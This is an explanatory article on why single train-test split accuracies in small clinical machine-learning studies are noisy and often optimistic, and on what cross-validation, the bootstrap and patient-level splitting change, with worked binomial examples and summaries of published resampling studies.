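# Single-split accuracy reports in clinical machine learning and what cross-validation changes

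## What a reported accuracy estimates

A diagnostic classifier is a program that uses measurements from a patient, such as a scan, a voice recording or a set of blood values, to predict whether that patient has a particular disease. Researchers usually build one by machine learning. They collect data from people whose diagnosis doctors have already established, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions match those diagnoses. A close match proves little, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any data, so the researchers also test the model on people whose data the algorithm did not use. Medical datasets are often small, and many studies run this test only once, on a fifth or a third of the patients.

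In an invented example with ordinary proportions, a hospital team has data from 120 people, 60 of whom have the disease. The team trains a model on 96 of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 24, of whom 12 are sick and 12 are healthy. The model labels 21 of the 24 correctly, and the team publishes a classifier that is "88% accurate".

The score estimates how often the model would be right on new patients like the 24 it was tested on, whose diagnoses doctors already knew. If the hospital used it on the next 1,000 such people, the model would label about 880 correctly. This forecast depends on the new patients being similar to those in the dataset, half of whom are sick, and few clinics see such a mix.

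### The terms, on 120 patients

The 96 patients are the *training data* and the 24 are the *test data*. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly, here 21/24 or 87.5%. It combines the model's results on sick and healthy people, which sensitivity and specificity measure separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people whom the model labels sick, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it labels healthy. If the model labels 10 of the 12 sick people correctly, its sensitivity is 83% and its specificity is 11/12 or 92%.

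Accuracy depends on the mix of patients, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 clinic visitors of whom 100 are sick, the same sensitivity and specificity would give correct labels to about 83 sick and 825 healthy people, an accuracy of 91%. A program that called everybody healthy would score 90%. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial with a teaching example that also has 120 observations, describes a test set of 18 with a single positive case. Labelling 17 of the 18 correctly gives an accuracy of 94.4%, but that figure provides almost no information about whether the model can find the disease.

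Most classifiers compute a score for each patient and classify those above some threshold as sick. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or c statistic) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick person above a random healthy one. Twelve sick and twelve healthy people make 144 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. If the sick person has the higher score in 130 of them, the AUC is 130/144, or 0.90. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

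The team used a *single split*, or hold-out, dividing the data once into a training part and a test part and measuring accuracy on the test part. A random number generator makes the division, and the *seed* is the number that determines which patients go in each part. Patient 17 may land in the test part with seed 1 and in the training part with seed 2. The published accuracy therefore depends on the seed, which has no medical meaning.

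In *k-fold cross-validation*, every patient is in the test group once. With k = 5, the procedure randomly divides the 120 patients into five groups of 24, trains a model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this with each group as the test group. The reported figure is the average of the five results, which come from five different models. *Repeated cross-validation* runs the same procedure several times with other random divisions and averages again. These methods are already common in some fields. Of the 80 articles in the review *Voice disorders classification using machine learning*, 52 used cross-validation and 25 used a held-out portion of the data.

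Each round has to repeat the whole *pipeline*, from preprocessing and feature selection to tuning and fitting. Tuning means choosing *hyperparameters*, settings of the learning method that the analyst or a search procedure picks, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. *Nested cross-validation* makes all these choices only in an inner loop within each training part.

*Bootstrap validation* resamples the patients with replacement. From 120 patients, the computer draws 120 times, returning each patient to the pool before the next draw, so some patients appear two or three times and about 44 do not appear at all. In one version, the team trains a model on the drawn patients and tests it on the 44. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) sets out another version step by step. The team first trains a model on all 120 patients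 and scores it on the same 120, which gives the *apparent performance*, say 95%. The team then trains a new model on a bootstrap sample and scores it on that sample (say 96%) and on the original 120 (say 88%), a gap of 8 points. The average gap over some 500 bootstrap samples estimates the *optimism*, the amount by which a reported performance exceeds what the model would achieve on new patients. If the average is also 8 points, the corrected performance is 95 − 8 = 87%.

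All of these methods are forms of *internal validation*, which estimates performance by splitting or resampling the development data. *External validation* tests the finished model on patients from another place, time or study. The 24 test patients do not count as external. Papers often call such a set "independent", but Collins and colleagues object to the label because the training and test patients come from the same source. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) found ten studies whose internal and external results could be compared, and external performance was lower in eight of them.

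In medicine, "validation data" usually means data for evaluating a finished model, but in computer science it means data held back for tuning, which is part of development. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, found that of 201 papers on deep learning for medical images, 118 used the term for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. Guidance documents also differ. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging bias in prediction studies, apply "validation data" to any data used to evaluate a model, whereas the *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, written for studies that extract numerical features from scans, reserves "validation set" for tuning. A reader who sees a "validation accuracy" of 88% therefore has to find out whether those patients influenced any choice made during development,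 because if they did, the figure is not a test result.

### This model, or the pipeline that produced it

The 88% can estimate two different things. One is the accuracy of this fitted model, with the coefficients it learned from these 96 patients. The other is the average accuracy the pipeline reaches when training on different samples of 96 patients of this kind.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the risk of a fitted model from the risk of the pipeline that produces it. Each prediction scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of a fitted model f, R(f), is its expected score on a new patient, which is one minus its true accuracy. The risk of the pipeline at training size n is the average of R(f) over all the training sets of n patients that the population could have supplied. Suppose there were only three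 possible training sets of 96 patients, and they gave models with true accuracies of 79%, 82% and 85%. The pipeline's accuracy would be 82%, even for a team that had the third training set and therefore a model with 85% accuracy.

A hold-out set gives a direct estimate of the accuracy of f, because the 24 patients had no part in producing it. The pipeline's accuracy is much harder to establish. Luo and Barber prove that no procedure that only runs the algorithm and observes the results can support a strong statistical test of the pipeline's risk, unless the number of available patients is many times n. Here, 120 patients are available and n is 96. The team can still estimate the pipeline's accuracy, but it cannot give a useful guarantee for that estimate without further assumptions. Researchers often conclude that a method "performs well" on a disease, which is a claim about the pipeline,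 when their evidence comes from one model.

After testing the model, a sensible team retrains it on all 120 patients before deployment, since more data usually make a better model. The final model is therefore not the one that was tested, and no unused patients remain to test it on. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for linear regression, cross-validation tracks the average error over other training sets from the same population better than it tracks the error of the specific model fitted. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same patient measurements but freshly drawn outcomes would be exactly as informative about the first model's error as cross-validating the first model's own data. The same holds for the bootstrap, and for a single split when the team refits on all the data afterwards. The proof covers ordinary least squares with well-behaved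 noise. Applying it to a neural network trained on scans is an extrapolation, though statisticians had noticed the weak link between cross-validation estimates and the error of the specific model well before.

A hospital that wants to install the model needs the accuracy of that model, while a researcher comparing learning methods needs the accuracy of the pipeline.

### Four ways to miss the truth

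With only 24 test patients, each is worth 4.2 percentage points, so one borderline case decides between 83% and 88%. If the 24 patients have been used for nothing else, the average result over all the test sets that could have been drawn is the model's true accuracy. A single untouched split is therefore noisy but not optimistic on average, and the optimism in published figures must have another source. Cross-validation reduces the noise because it tests all 120 patients, so each counts for 0.8 points and the result depends much less on one seed. But the 120 are still a small sample of all patients, and repeating the procedure does not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

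A model trained on 96 patients is usually a little worse than a final model trained on all 120, so its test accuracy tends to understate the final model's accuracy. Cross-validation has the same bias. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the effective training size as N − N/k, which is 96 for five folds of 120 patients, the same as in the single split. Ten folds raise it to 108, and leaving out one patient at a time raises it to 119.

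The loss in accuracy from training on slightly fewer cases is often trivial. In a simulation with 90 cases and ten predictors, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) found an average prediction error of 0.859 when training on 80 cases and 0.851 when training on all 90, a difference far smaller than the variation in the estimate itself. The loss can be larger when there are many features and only a few of them matter, a setting in which Bates and colleagues warn that a method may behave quite differently at the two sample sizes. The loss is also substantial when a small dataset is split 70/30. Collins and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and predicted death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. A model trained on the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, models trained on 70% of the data had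 clearly lower AUCs on the remaining 30%, and those AUCs varied widely.

Reporting only the best of several results tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose a team splits its data with five random seeds and gets 18, 19, 20, 20 and 21 correct out of 24. Each result is a fair estimate, and their average is 82%. If the team publishes only the best result, the reported accuracy is 88%. Collins and colleagues liken this re-splitting to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until the result is significant. The same thing happens, even without bad intent, when a team compares six algorithms on the test patients and reports only the best one.

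Cross-validated accuracy varies less from seed to seed than single-split accuracy, so a lucky seed inflates it less. Cross-validation does not remove the bias that arises when a team compares several pipelines and reports the best one's cross-validated score. It can even inflate accuracy more than a single split does. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) generated pure noise, for which true accuracy is 50%. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation gave strongly inflated accuracies when feature selection and tuning had used all the data. A train/test split that kept the test cases out of those steps did not.

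**Data leakage** occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. One form is selecting features on all 120 patients before splitting the data. Another can occur when a dataset has repeated measurements of each patient. Public collections of Parkinson's voice data hold six or seven recordings per participant, and according to *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), later studies of these datasets repeatedly split the recordings at random. Such a *record-level split* puts the same person's voice in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by recognising the person. A *patient-level split* keeps all of a patient's data in the same set.

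Cross-validation does not repair leakage. It repeats the leak in every fold, so the average is still wrong but looks stable. It can also miss flaws in the data themselves. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, a 2026 case study of children's chest X-rays, reports a classifier trained only on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496, about chance, on the dataset's official test set. The official test set exposed the flaw because its files lacked the quirks of the training pool. A random hold-out from that pool would have missed it, as cross-validation did.

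### Why the datasets are small

A test set of a thousand patients would remove most of the noise, but collecting data from that many patients takes a lot of time and money. Vabalas and colleagues estimate that collecting one autistic adult's data takes 1.5 to 4 hours of an experimenter's time and 3.5 to 6 hours of the participant's, including travel, and volunteers are hard to find. Varoquaux (2017) points out in *Cross-validation failure* that scanning many people for brain imaging can cost more than a typical grant allows. Archived images still have to be annotated, which Kim and colleagues describe as slow and costly too.

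Reviews have found that study samples are usually small. Varoquaux combined 642 neuroimaging studies and found a median of 89 samples, some of which were repeated trials and not separate people. In the 55 autism studies that Vabalas and colleagues collected up to April 2019, the median was 80 participants. Samples in newer studies are not much larger. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a median of 105 participants in Parkinson's studies from 2020 to early 2026. The median was 128 in *Coronary artery disease diagnosis with signal processing and machine learning*, a review of 40 heart-sound studies, and 287 in *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, which covers studies of molecular data.

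In 46 of the 264 Parkinson's studies, the authors counted only recordings, images or signals and gave no usable number of people, which can hide a small sample. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from 30 people, where the sample size for a claim about new patients is 30. Even at the autism median of 80 real participants, a team that keeps a fifth for testing has only 16 people in its test set, and each of them changes the accuracy by more than six percentage points.

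## How far one train-test split can move the result

Suppose that the hospital team's classifier has a true accuracy of 75%, so that each of the 24 test patients independently has a 75% chance of being labeled correctly. The number of correct labels then follows a binomial distribution. The most likely count is 18, or 75%, but fewer than one test set in five gives exactly 18.

### Counting errors on a small test set

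Score each patient 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If the true accuracy is p, that score has a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variances of independent patients add up, so the number of correct labels among n patients has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is therefore

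√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1875/24) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 percentage points.

The team in the example got 21 of 24 labels right and published an accuracy of 88%. If the true accuracy is 75%, the chances of 21, 22, 23 and 24 correct labels are 7.5%, 3.1%, 0.8% and 0.1%, which add up to 11.5%. About one team in nine would therefore reach 88% or more with this classifier by chance. An equally large error in the other direction is about as likely, since 12.1% of test sets would give 15 or fewer correct labels, an accuracy of at most 62.5%.

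Larger test sets narrow the spread, though slowly. For a true accuracy of 75%, the binomial law gives these figures:

| Test patients | Standard deviation (points) | Range holding about 95% of results | Chance of scoring 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.8 | 58–92% | 11.5% |
| 50 | 6.1 | 62–86% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 4.3 | 66–83% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 2.5 | 70–80% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 72–78% | practically zero |

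The standard deviation of measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of test patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Sensitivity and specificity are noisier than accuracy because each uses only part of the test set. With 12 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 75%, the standard deviation of measured sensitivity is 12.5 percentage points. Results vary somewhat less for better classifiers. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation of measured accuracy for 24 test patients falls to 6.1 points.

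Varoquaux used the binomial law to calculate that, for a 75% accurate classifier tested on 100 cases, one result in twenty is more than about 7 points above the true accuracy and one in twenty is more than about 7 points below it. Varoquaux calls this a best case. The binomial law assumes that the test cases are independent, but brain-imaging datasets often include several correlated measurements from the same person. It also treats the model as fixed, although a different split would have produced a different model.

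Varoquaux used a public contest as a check on real data. Entrants had to recognise schizophrenia from the brain scans of 144 people, and the organisers scored every entry on two separate test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. For 90% of entries, the two scores differed by at most about 15 points. Varoquaux estimates the error of a single score as half of that, or about 7.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference should instead be divided by √2, which gives about 11 points. The binomial law gives 13 points for test sets of that size and a classifier with 75% accuracy.

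### A thousand splits of the same brain scans

An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, measured how much the result changes when patients are split differently into training and test sets. They used brain tumour data from one hospital in Seoul. For the easy task, they took numerical features, such as measures of a tumour's shape and texture, from the MRI scans of 167 patients and had a model tell 109 glioblastomas, which start in the brain, from 58 metastases, which spread there from elsewhere. Earlier studies of this task had reported AUCs as high as 0.956. The hard task was to tell 163 low-grade from 95 high-grade meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, in 258 patients. The researchers also made a half-size version of each dataset by dropping half of the patients at random.

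They then split each of the four datasets 1,000 times, using seeds 0 to 999, with 70% of patients for training and 30% for testing. Each time, the same pipeline standardised the features, kept those that differed most between the two classes in the training part, and fitted a LASSO model, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero. Five-fold cross-validation inside the training part chose the number of features (20 to 55) and the strength of the penalty. The researchers had taken the range of 20 to 55 from an earlier pass over the datasets, in which they looked for the smallest gap between training and test results. The test sets therefore had some influence on the pipeline, though this can hardly explain the differences between seeds.

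| Task | Patients | Mean test AUC | Standard deviation across 1,000 splits | Mean gap between cross-validated and test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 167 | 0.928 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Easy, half the patients | about 83 | 0.879 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| Hard | 258 | 0.799 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Hard, half the patients | 129 | 0.697 | 0.073 | 0.092 |

On the hard task with 129 patients, a standard deviation of 0.073 means about a third of the seeds gave an AUC below 0.62 or above 0.77. Halving the number of test patients should by itself multiply the standard deviation by √2, or about 1.4. The observed factors were 1.9 and 1.6. The models also had fewer training patients, which made them worse on average and more variable, and lower AUCs are harder to measure precisely.

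All 1,000 splits reshuffle the same patients, so a single test result can lie further from the truth than the spread between seeds suggests.

An and colleagues seem to have averaged the size of each gap in the last column and ignored its direction, so 0.092 probably does not mean that cross-validation in the training part overstated the test AUC by that much on average. When errors follow a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation of their sizes is about three quarters of their mean size, and for the four datasets this ratio is between 0.76 and 0.82. An and colleagues conclude that harder tasks can give more over-optimistic results, but their table supports a weaker claim, that harder tasks and smaller samples give larger errors in both directions.

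On the hard dataset, the same pipeline gave very different results on two splits. With seed 346, the model had a cross-validated AUC of 0.882 in the training part and 0.667 on the test patients. With seed 602, it had 0.709 in training and 0.911 in testing. A team that used seed 346 would conclude that its model had overfitted, while one that used seed 602 would have an excellent result to publish. The usual 95% confidence intervals for the two test AUCs, 0.539–0.796 and 0.847–0.976, do not overlap. The researchers chose these extreme cases from 1,000 splits, and both test AUCs lie between two and three standard deviations from the average of 0.799. A third split, with seed 106, gave similar AUCs in training (0.830) and testing (0.821). The easy task also had extreme splits, with AUCs of 0.980 in training and 0.761 in testing for one seed, and 0.888 and 0.995 for another.

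A high training figure goes with a low test figure because the dataset holds a fixed number of typical, easily classified patients, and each one that the seed sends to the training part is missing from the test part. An and colleagues plotted this for models that used only two features, the roundness and flatness of the tumour. In one split, a straight line separated the two grades well among the training patients, but many of the test patients lay on the wrong side of it, and the AUC fell from 0.797 in training to 0.550 in testing. The split with seed 602 again gave a much better result in testing (0.894) than in training (0.610), although this was a different kind of model with far fewer features, so the unusual result came from how the patients were divided.

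Splits with better training results also had worse test results in a larger breast cancer dataset. Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, used the mammograms of 700 women with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, to predict which of them would turn out to have invasive disease. They shuffled the women 40 times into 400 training and 300 test cases, and the test AUC of a regression model on image features ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. The review *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2026) reports that training performance accounted for 78 to 80% of the variation in test performance among the regression models. Only 114 of the 700 women had invasive disease, or about 49 in a test set of 300. The size of the smaller group limits the precision of an AUC, so the test results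 were much less precise than 300 cases would suggest.

### When four validation methods meet the unluckiest splits

An and colleagues also tested whether a better validation procedure within the training set would have predicted a poor test result. They compared five-fold cross-validation, five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, nested cross-validation, and a bootstrap that tests on the left-out patients, averaged over ten draws. They ran the comparison on 20 of the 1,000 splits, chosen from those in the meningioma data where cross-validation had given a higher AUC than the test set. Ten had the largest gaps and ten came from the middle of the range. The figures are medians over ten splits.

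| Method in the training part | Estimated AUC, middling gaps | Gap to test AUC | Estimated AUC, largest gaps | Gap to test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.824 | 0.066 | 0.861 | 0.184 |
| Same, ten repetitions | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.863 | 0.187 |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.809 | 0.045 | 0.844 | 0.166 |
| Bootstrap | 0.758 | 0.005 | 0.806 | 0.134 |

The bootstrap comes out best in both groups, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in optimism. But the selection favours any method that gives lower estimates, because all 20 splits were chosen for having an ordinary cross-validation estimate above the test result. Simply subtracting 0.06 from each estimate would also have looked good on these splits, but bad on splits like the one with seed 602, where the test AUC was higher. The bootstrap can be expected to give lower estimates because each of its models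 learns from only about 63% of the different patients in the training part.

The comparison also treats the test AUC as the model's true performance. In the ten splits with the largest gaps, the median test AUC was about 0.677, which is 0.12 below the average for this task over all 1,000 splits. The cross-validated AUC of 0.861 was only 0.06 above that average. So most of the gap came from unusually hard test sets, which no method using only the training patients could have predicted. The experiment shows that none of the four methods protects a team from an unlucky split, but it can't rank them. That would require a comparison on splits that the researchers had not chosen based on the results.

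### Separating the test set from the training set

In a smaller dataset, the training set and the test set are both smaller, and either could cause a wide spread of results. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, separated the two effects by drawing small samples from a large dataset. It contained brain scans of 2,240 people from a contest in which 49 teams tried to tell patients with major depression from healthy people. The best team reached a balanced accuracy of 65% on people whose data the organisers had held back. Smaller studies of the same problem had reported accuracies of 80% or more.

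Flint and colleagues used a linear support-vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to distinguish 934 patients from 934 healthy people. When trained and tested on large parts of this sample, it was 61% accurate. They then ran three experiments, each with 1,000 random draws at every sample size from 4 to 150.

In one experiment they imitated a complete small study by drawing a sample, training on everyone but one person, testing on that person, and repeating this until they had tested everybody. In another they varied only the training set and tested every model on 300 people. In the last they trained a single model on 1,254 people and varied only the test set, drawing small groups from 300 people the model had never seen. As a control, they also tested a program that ignored the scans and guessed, so its true accuracy was 50%.

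| What varied | 20 people: lowest to highest accuracy (standard deviation) | 100 people: lowest to highest accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study, leaving one person out at a time | 10–95% (15 points) | 35–81% (6 points) |
| Only the training set | 32–69% (7 points) | 51–70% (3 points) |
| Only the test set, one fixed model | 35–95% (10 points) | 51–79% (4 points) |
| Only the test set, guessing | 15–85% (11 points) | 39–63% (4 points) |

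The same model, with the same coefficients, scored anywhere from 35% to 95% depending only on which 20 people were in the test set. The binomial distribution predicts almost exactly this spread, since a classifier that is right two times in three has a standard deviation of 10.5 points on 20 cases. The guessing program, which didn't use the scans, had nearly the same spread. The spread comes from counting correct answers in a small test set, so it would also occur with heart sounds or blood tests. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test-set experiment with 48 other pipelines, including random forests and versions with feature selection.

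Small training sets affected the results differently from small test sets. When each model was tested on 300 people, accuracy never rose much above 70%, even with only 20 people in the training set, though it sometimes fell as low as 32%. An unlucky training sample makes a model worse, and testing on many people reveals this. A small test set can push the measured accuracy above the true accuracy of any version of the model.

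Flint and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on larger test sets, and report that accuracy stopped rising once the training set had 30 people. In their supplement, however, average accuracy still rose slowly, from 61% with 30 training cases to 64% with 100. They attribute the early plateau to the simple rule that a linear model learns, and expect complex models to need more data. The result does not hold for every dataset. In the brain tumour data, halving the number of patients lowered mean test AUC by 0.05 on the easy task and 0.10 on the hard one.

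### Why 13% of test sets of 100 came out above 70%

In the experiment with the fixed model, Flint and colleagues report that the model's overall accuracy was 61%, that the standard deviation on test sets of 100 people was 4 points, and that such a test set had a 13% chance of reaching 70% or more. The 13% figure looks impossible given the other two, because 70% is more than two standard deviations above 61%, and a result that far out should occur in about 1 or 2% of draws.

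The supplement to Flint and colleagues' study resolves this. The 61% came from a separate held-out group (314 people according to the methods section, 268 according to the results). In the pool of 300 from which the researchers drew the small test sets, the same model was right 66% of the time. A score of 70% is only one standard deviation above 66%, so 13% is about what one would expect. If 61% is the better estimate of the model's true accuracy, its chance of scoring 70% or more on 100 new people is about 4%.

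The phrase "70% or higher" is also imprecise. For test sets of ten people, the supplement lists the same chance, 78%, for accuracies of at least 50% and at least 55%. Five correct labels out of ten would meet the first threshold but not the second, so the two chances should differ. The columns must therefore give the chance of scoring above each threshold. The study's 30% chance for test sets of 20 people is then the chance of 15 or more correct labels, an accuracy of at least 75%. Including 14 correct labels, exactly 70%, would raise it to about 45%.

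One fixed model scored 61% on one group of about 300 people and 66% on another. The standard deviation of such a difference is about 4 points, so the 5-point gap is consistent with the ordinary sampling variation that the study examines. The experiment slightly understated this variation because it drew its test sets from a single pool. Each test set of 150 people contained half of the pool, so any two shared many members. The standard deviation at that size was 3 points, compared with almost 4 under the binomial law for fresh patients.

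The errors can be in either direction, and Flint and colleagues note that their effect applies equally to underestimates. In the experiment with the fixed model, the mean accuracy was 66 or 67% at every test-set size from 10 to 150. In the imitation of complete small studies, the mean was lower for 20 people (56%) than for 100 (60%), because models trained on 19 people are worse. The journal version corrects "overestimation" in one sentence of the preprint to "misestimation". Noise biases reported accuracy upward only when somebody favours the high results, such as an author choosing among seeds or an editor choosing among papers.

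### Recent measurements on other small datasets

Several 2026 studies repeated their own train-test splits, showing how much the choice of split can change the result in ordinary practice. Some of them predict the course of a disease rather than a diagnosis, but the arithmetic of the test set is the same.

In *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026) predicted which of 165 liver cancer patients would die within a year. An 80/20 split left 33 patients for testing, 13 of whom had died. With their original seed, 42, a random forest had a test AUC of 0.892. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the tuning, with five more seeds. The random forest's AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.892 with a mean of 0.792, close to the 0.788 from nested cross-validation.

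Of the six seeds, seed 42 gave the best result for the random forest and for the other two algorithms in the study, whose results ranged from 0.658 to 0.862 and from 0.673 to 0.892. All three algorithms were tested on the same 33 patients in each split, so when the patients were easy to classify, all three did well. Agreement between several algorithms on one split therefore does little to confirm the result, although papers often present it as confirmation. The random forest's average over the other five seeds, about 0.772, was just below the confidence interval for its first result (0.776 to 0.979).

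In *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer*, Salzmann, Mocan and colleagues (2026) built a blood test to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart when scans cannot, using 25 patients with each kind. Their 80/20 split left ten patients for testing. If five of the ten have each cancer, the AUC is calculated from only 25 pairs of patients, and each pair accounts for 0.04 of it. Across 200 random splits, the mean test AUC was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.13. A quarter of the splits gave an AUC below 0.76, and another quarter gave one above 0.92.

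A strong model can reach a perfect score on a single split by luck. In *Noninvasive prediction of microvascular invasion in hepatocellular carcinoma* (2026), a study of liver MRI scans from 147 patients, the researchers split the data 7:3 into training and test sets 200 times. The mean held-out AUC was 0.938, and the middle 95% of results ran from 0.846 to 1.000, so in at least one split in forty the model perfectly separated patients with and without invasion. The researchers had chosen their best model before running the 200 splits, so the spread of the results is more informative than the mean.

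When few patients experience the outcome, the total number of patients can be even more misleading. *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction* (2026) includes a rerun of another group's published model for a childhood eye cancer, with ten different seeds. The C-index, the counterpart of the AUC for survival times, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the held-out patients. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Only 5 to 13 of the held-out patients in each split had experienced the event being predicted. With one seed, the software returned an impossible AUC of 1.003 for survival at one year, which the researchers attributed to the small number of events.

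*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues also found large differences between random seeds with a simple split on two other datasets, and much smaller differences with repeated cross-validation or the bootstrap.

Even with more than 100 test patients, a model's result can depend on which patients end up in the test set. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 564 patients would need a second operation after surgeons had drained a bleed on the surface of the brain. They tested their model on 142 patients and reported an AUC of 0.688, too low to be useful in the clinic. When they repeated the split 20 times, the AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The published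 AUC was slightly below the mean, and the best of the 20 splits would have made the model look much more promising.

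## How chance variation becomes an optimistic report

Chance variation makes a report optimistic when a team selects its best results, which often happens during ordinary work. Each time the team tries another seed, algorithm or measure of success, the new attempt could produce a good number by chance.

### The best of ten tries

Suppose again that the hospital team's classifier has a true accuracy of 75%. It then has an 11.5% chance of scoring 87.5% or higher on a test set of 24 patients. Across ten independent test sets of that size, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.885¹⁰, or about 70%.

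| Independent tries | Chance that at least one reaches 87.5% | Average of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 90.2% |

A team that tries ten times and publishes the best result would on average report 88% for a classifier that is right 75% of the time. The extra 13 points come entirely from choosing the best result. The best of ten results is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the true accuracy, and the standard deviation shrinks as the test set grows. With 100 test patients, the average best result would be about 82%.

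Ten seeds applied to the same 120 patients are not independent tries, so these figures are only a guide. Two random test sets of 24 share about five patients, and the two training sets share about 77 of their 96. If the model's prediction for each patient stayed the same from split to split, the results of any two splits would have a correlation of 0.2 (24/120), and the chance of reaching 87.5% at least once would fall from 70% to roughly 60%. In practice the predictions change too, because each split trains a different model. Ten algorithms tested on the same 24 patients overlap much more and amount to far fewer than ten independent tries. Some algorithms really are better than others, though, so part of the top algorithm's lead may be real.

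*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) lists choosing the "best" random seed among the ways to inflate an AUC. Papers rarely show this choice, but *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026) does. The study used brain scans to distinguish 20 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease from 20 healthy people, with four people in each test set. It reports one randomly drawn split as a baseline and another as a "best case", which it describes as an optimistic upper bound. A program that guessed would label all four people correctly in one draw out of 16 on average. The label lets readers discount the best case, which they could not do if it were the only figure reported.

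### Choosing among models when there is nothing to find

Researchers can measure how much of the best model's lead is luck by removing the signal from real data and seeing how well the best model still scores. Varoquaux did this with the brain scans of one volunteer who had looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other scanning session, so that the scans could no longer predict the labels and the expected accuracy was 50%.

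He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines on the scans. Each used one of two common classifiers, with or without a step that kept the most informative 100 to 2,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain image), and with or without smoothing of the image. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated accuracies lay between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who had only those four sessions could have published a respectable accuracy despite using cross-validation, even though there was no real effect to find.

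The choice of pipeline explains only part of the 71%. The average score across all pipelines also varied between subsets of sessions, which Varoquaux attributes to sampling noise or to changes such as the volunteer's wandering attention. On a lucky subset, most pipelines score too high, and picking the best one inflates the result further.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, ran a similar test on gene activity measurements from 62 colon samples, 40 of them tumours, and 102 prostate samples, 52 of them tumours. They shuffled the diagnoses 20 times and each time scored 124 variants of ten standard classification methods with five-fold cross-validation. The median of the lowest error rates from each shuffle was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, although the genes no longer held information about the diagnosis.

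An error rate of 31% is an accuracy of 69%, only 4 points better than calling every colon sample a tumour, which would be right 65% of the time. The median variant did worse than that rule, with an error of 43%, so choosing the best of the 124 variants lowered the error by 12 points. On the prostate data, it lowered the error by 11 points. Most of the gain on the colon data came from choosing among the ten methods. With the gene selection fixed in advance and only a few settings left open, the best method still had a median error of 34%. The same restriction left about half of the gain on the prostate data. Tuning every method properly and then reporting only the best one therefore leaves much of the optimism.

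Boulesteix and Strobl also ran the 124 variants with the true diagnoses on random subsamples containing 60% to 95% of the cases. The best variant's error stayed at 12–13% on the colon data and 5–6% on the prostate data, even though each method did worse as the samples shrank. Smaller samples also made the scores more scattered, so the best of them benefited more from luck, which roughly offset the methods' higher error.

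They suggest reporting the best result next to the median best result on shuffled labels. For the colon data, these are error rates of 11% and 31%. The comparison corrects for the number of tries, provided the team repeats all of them on the shuffled data.

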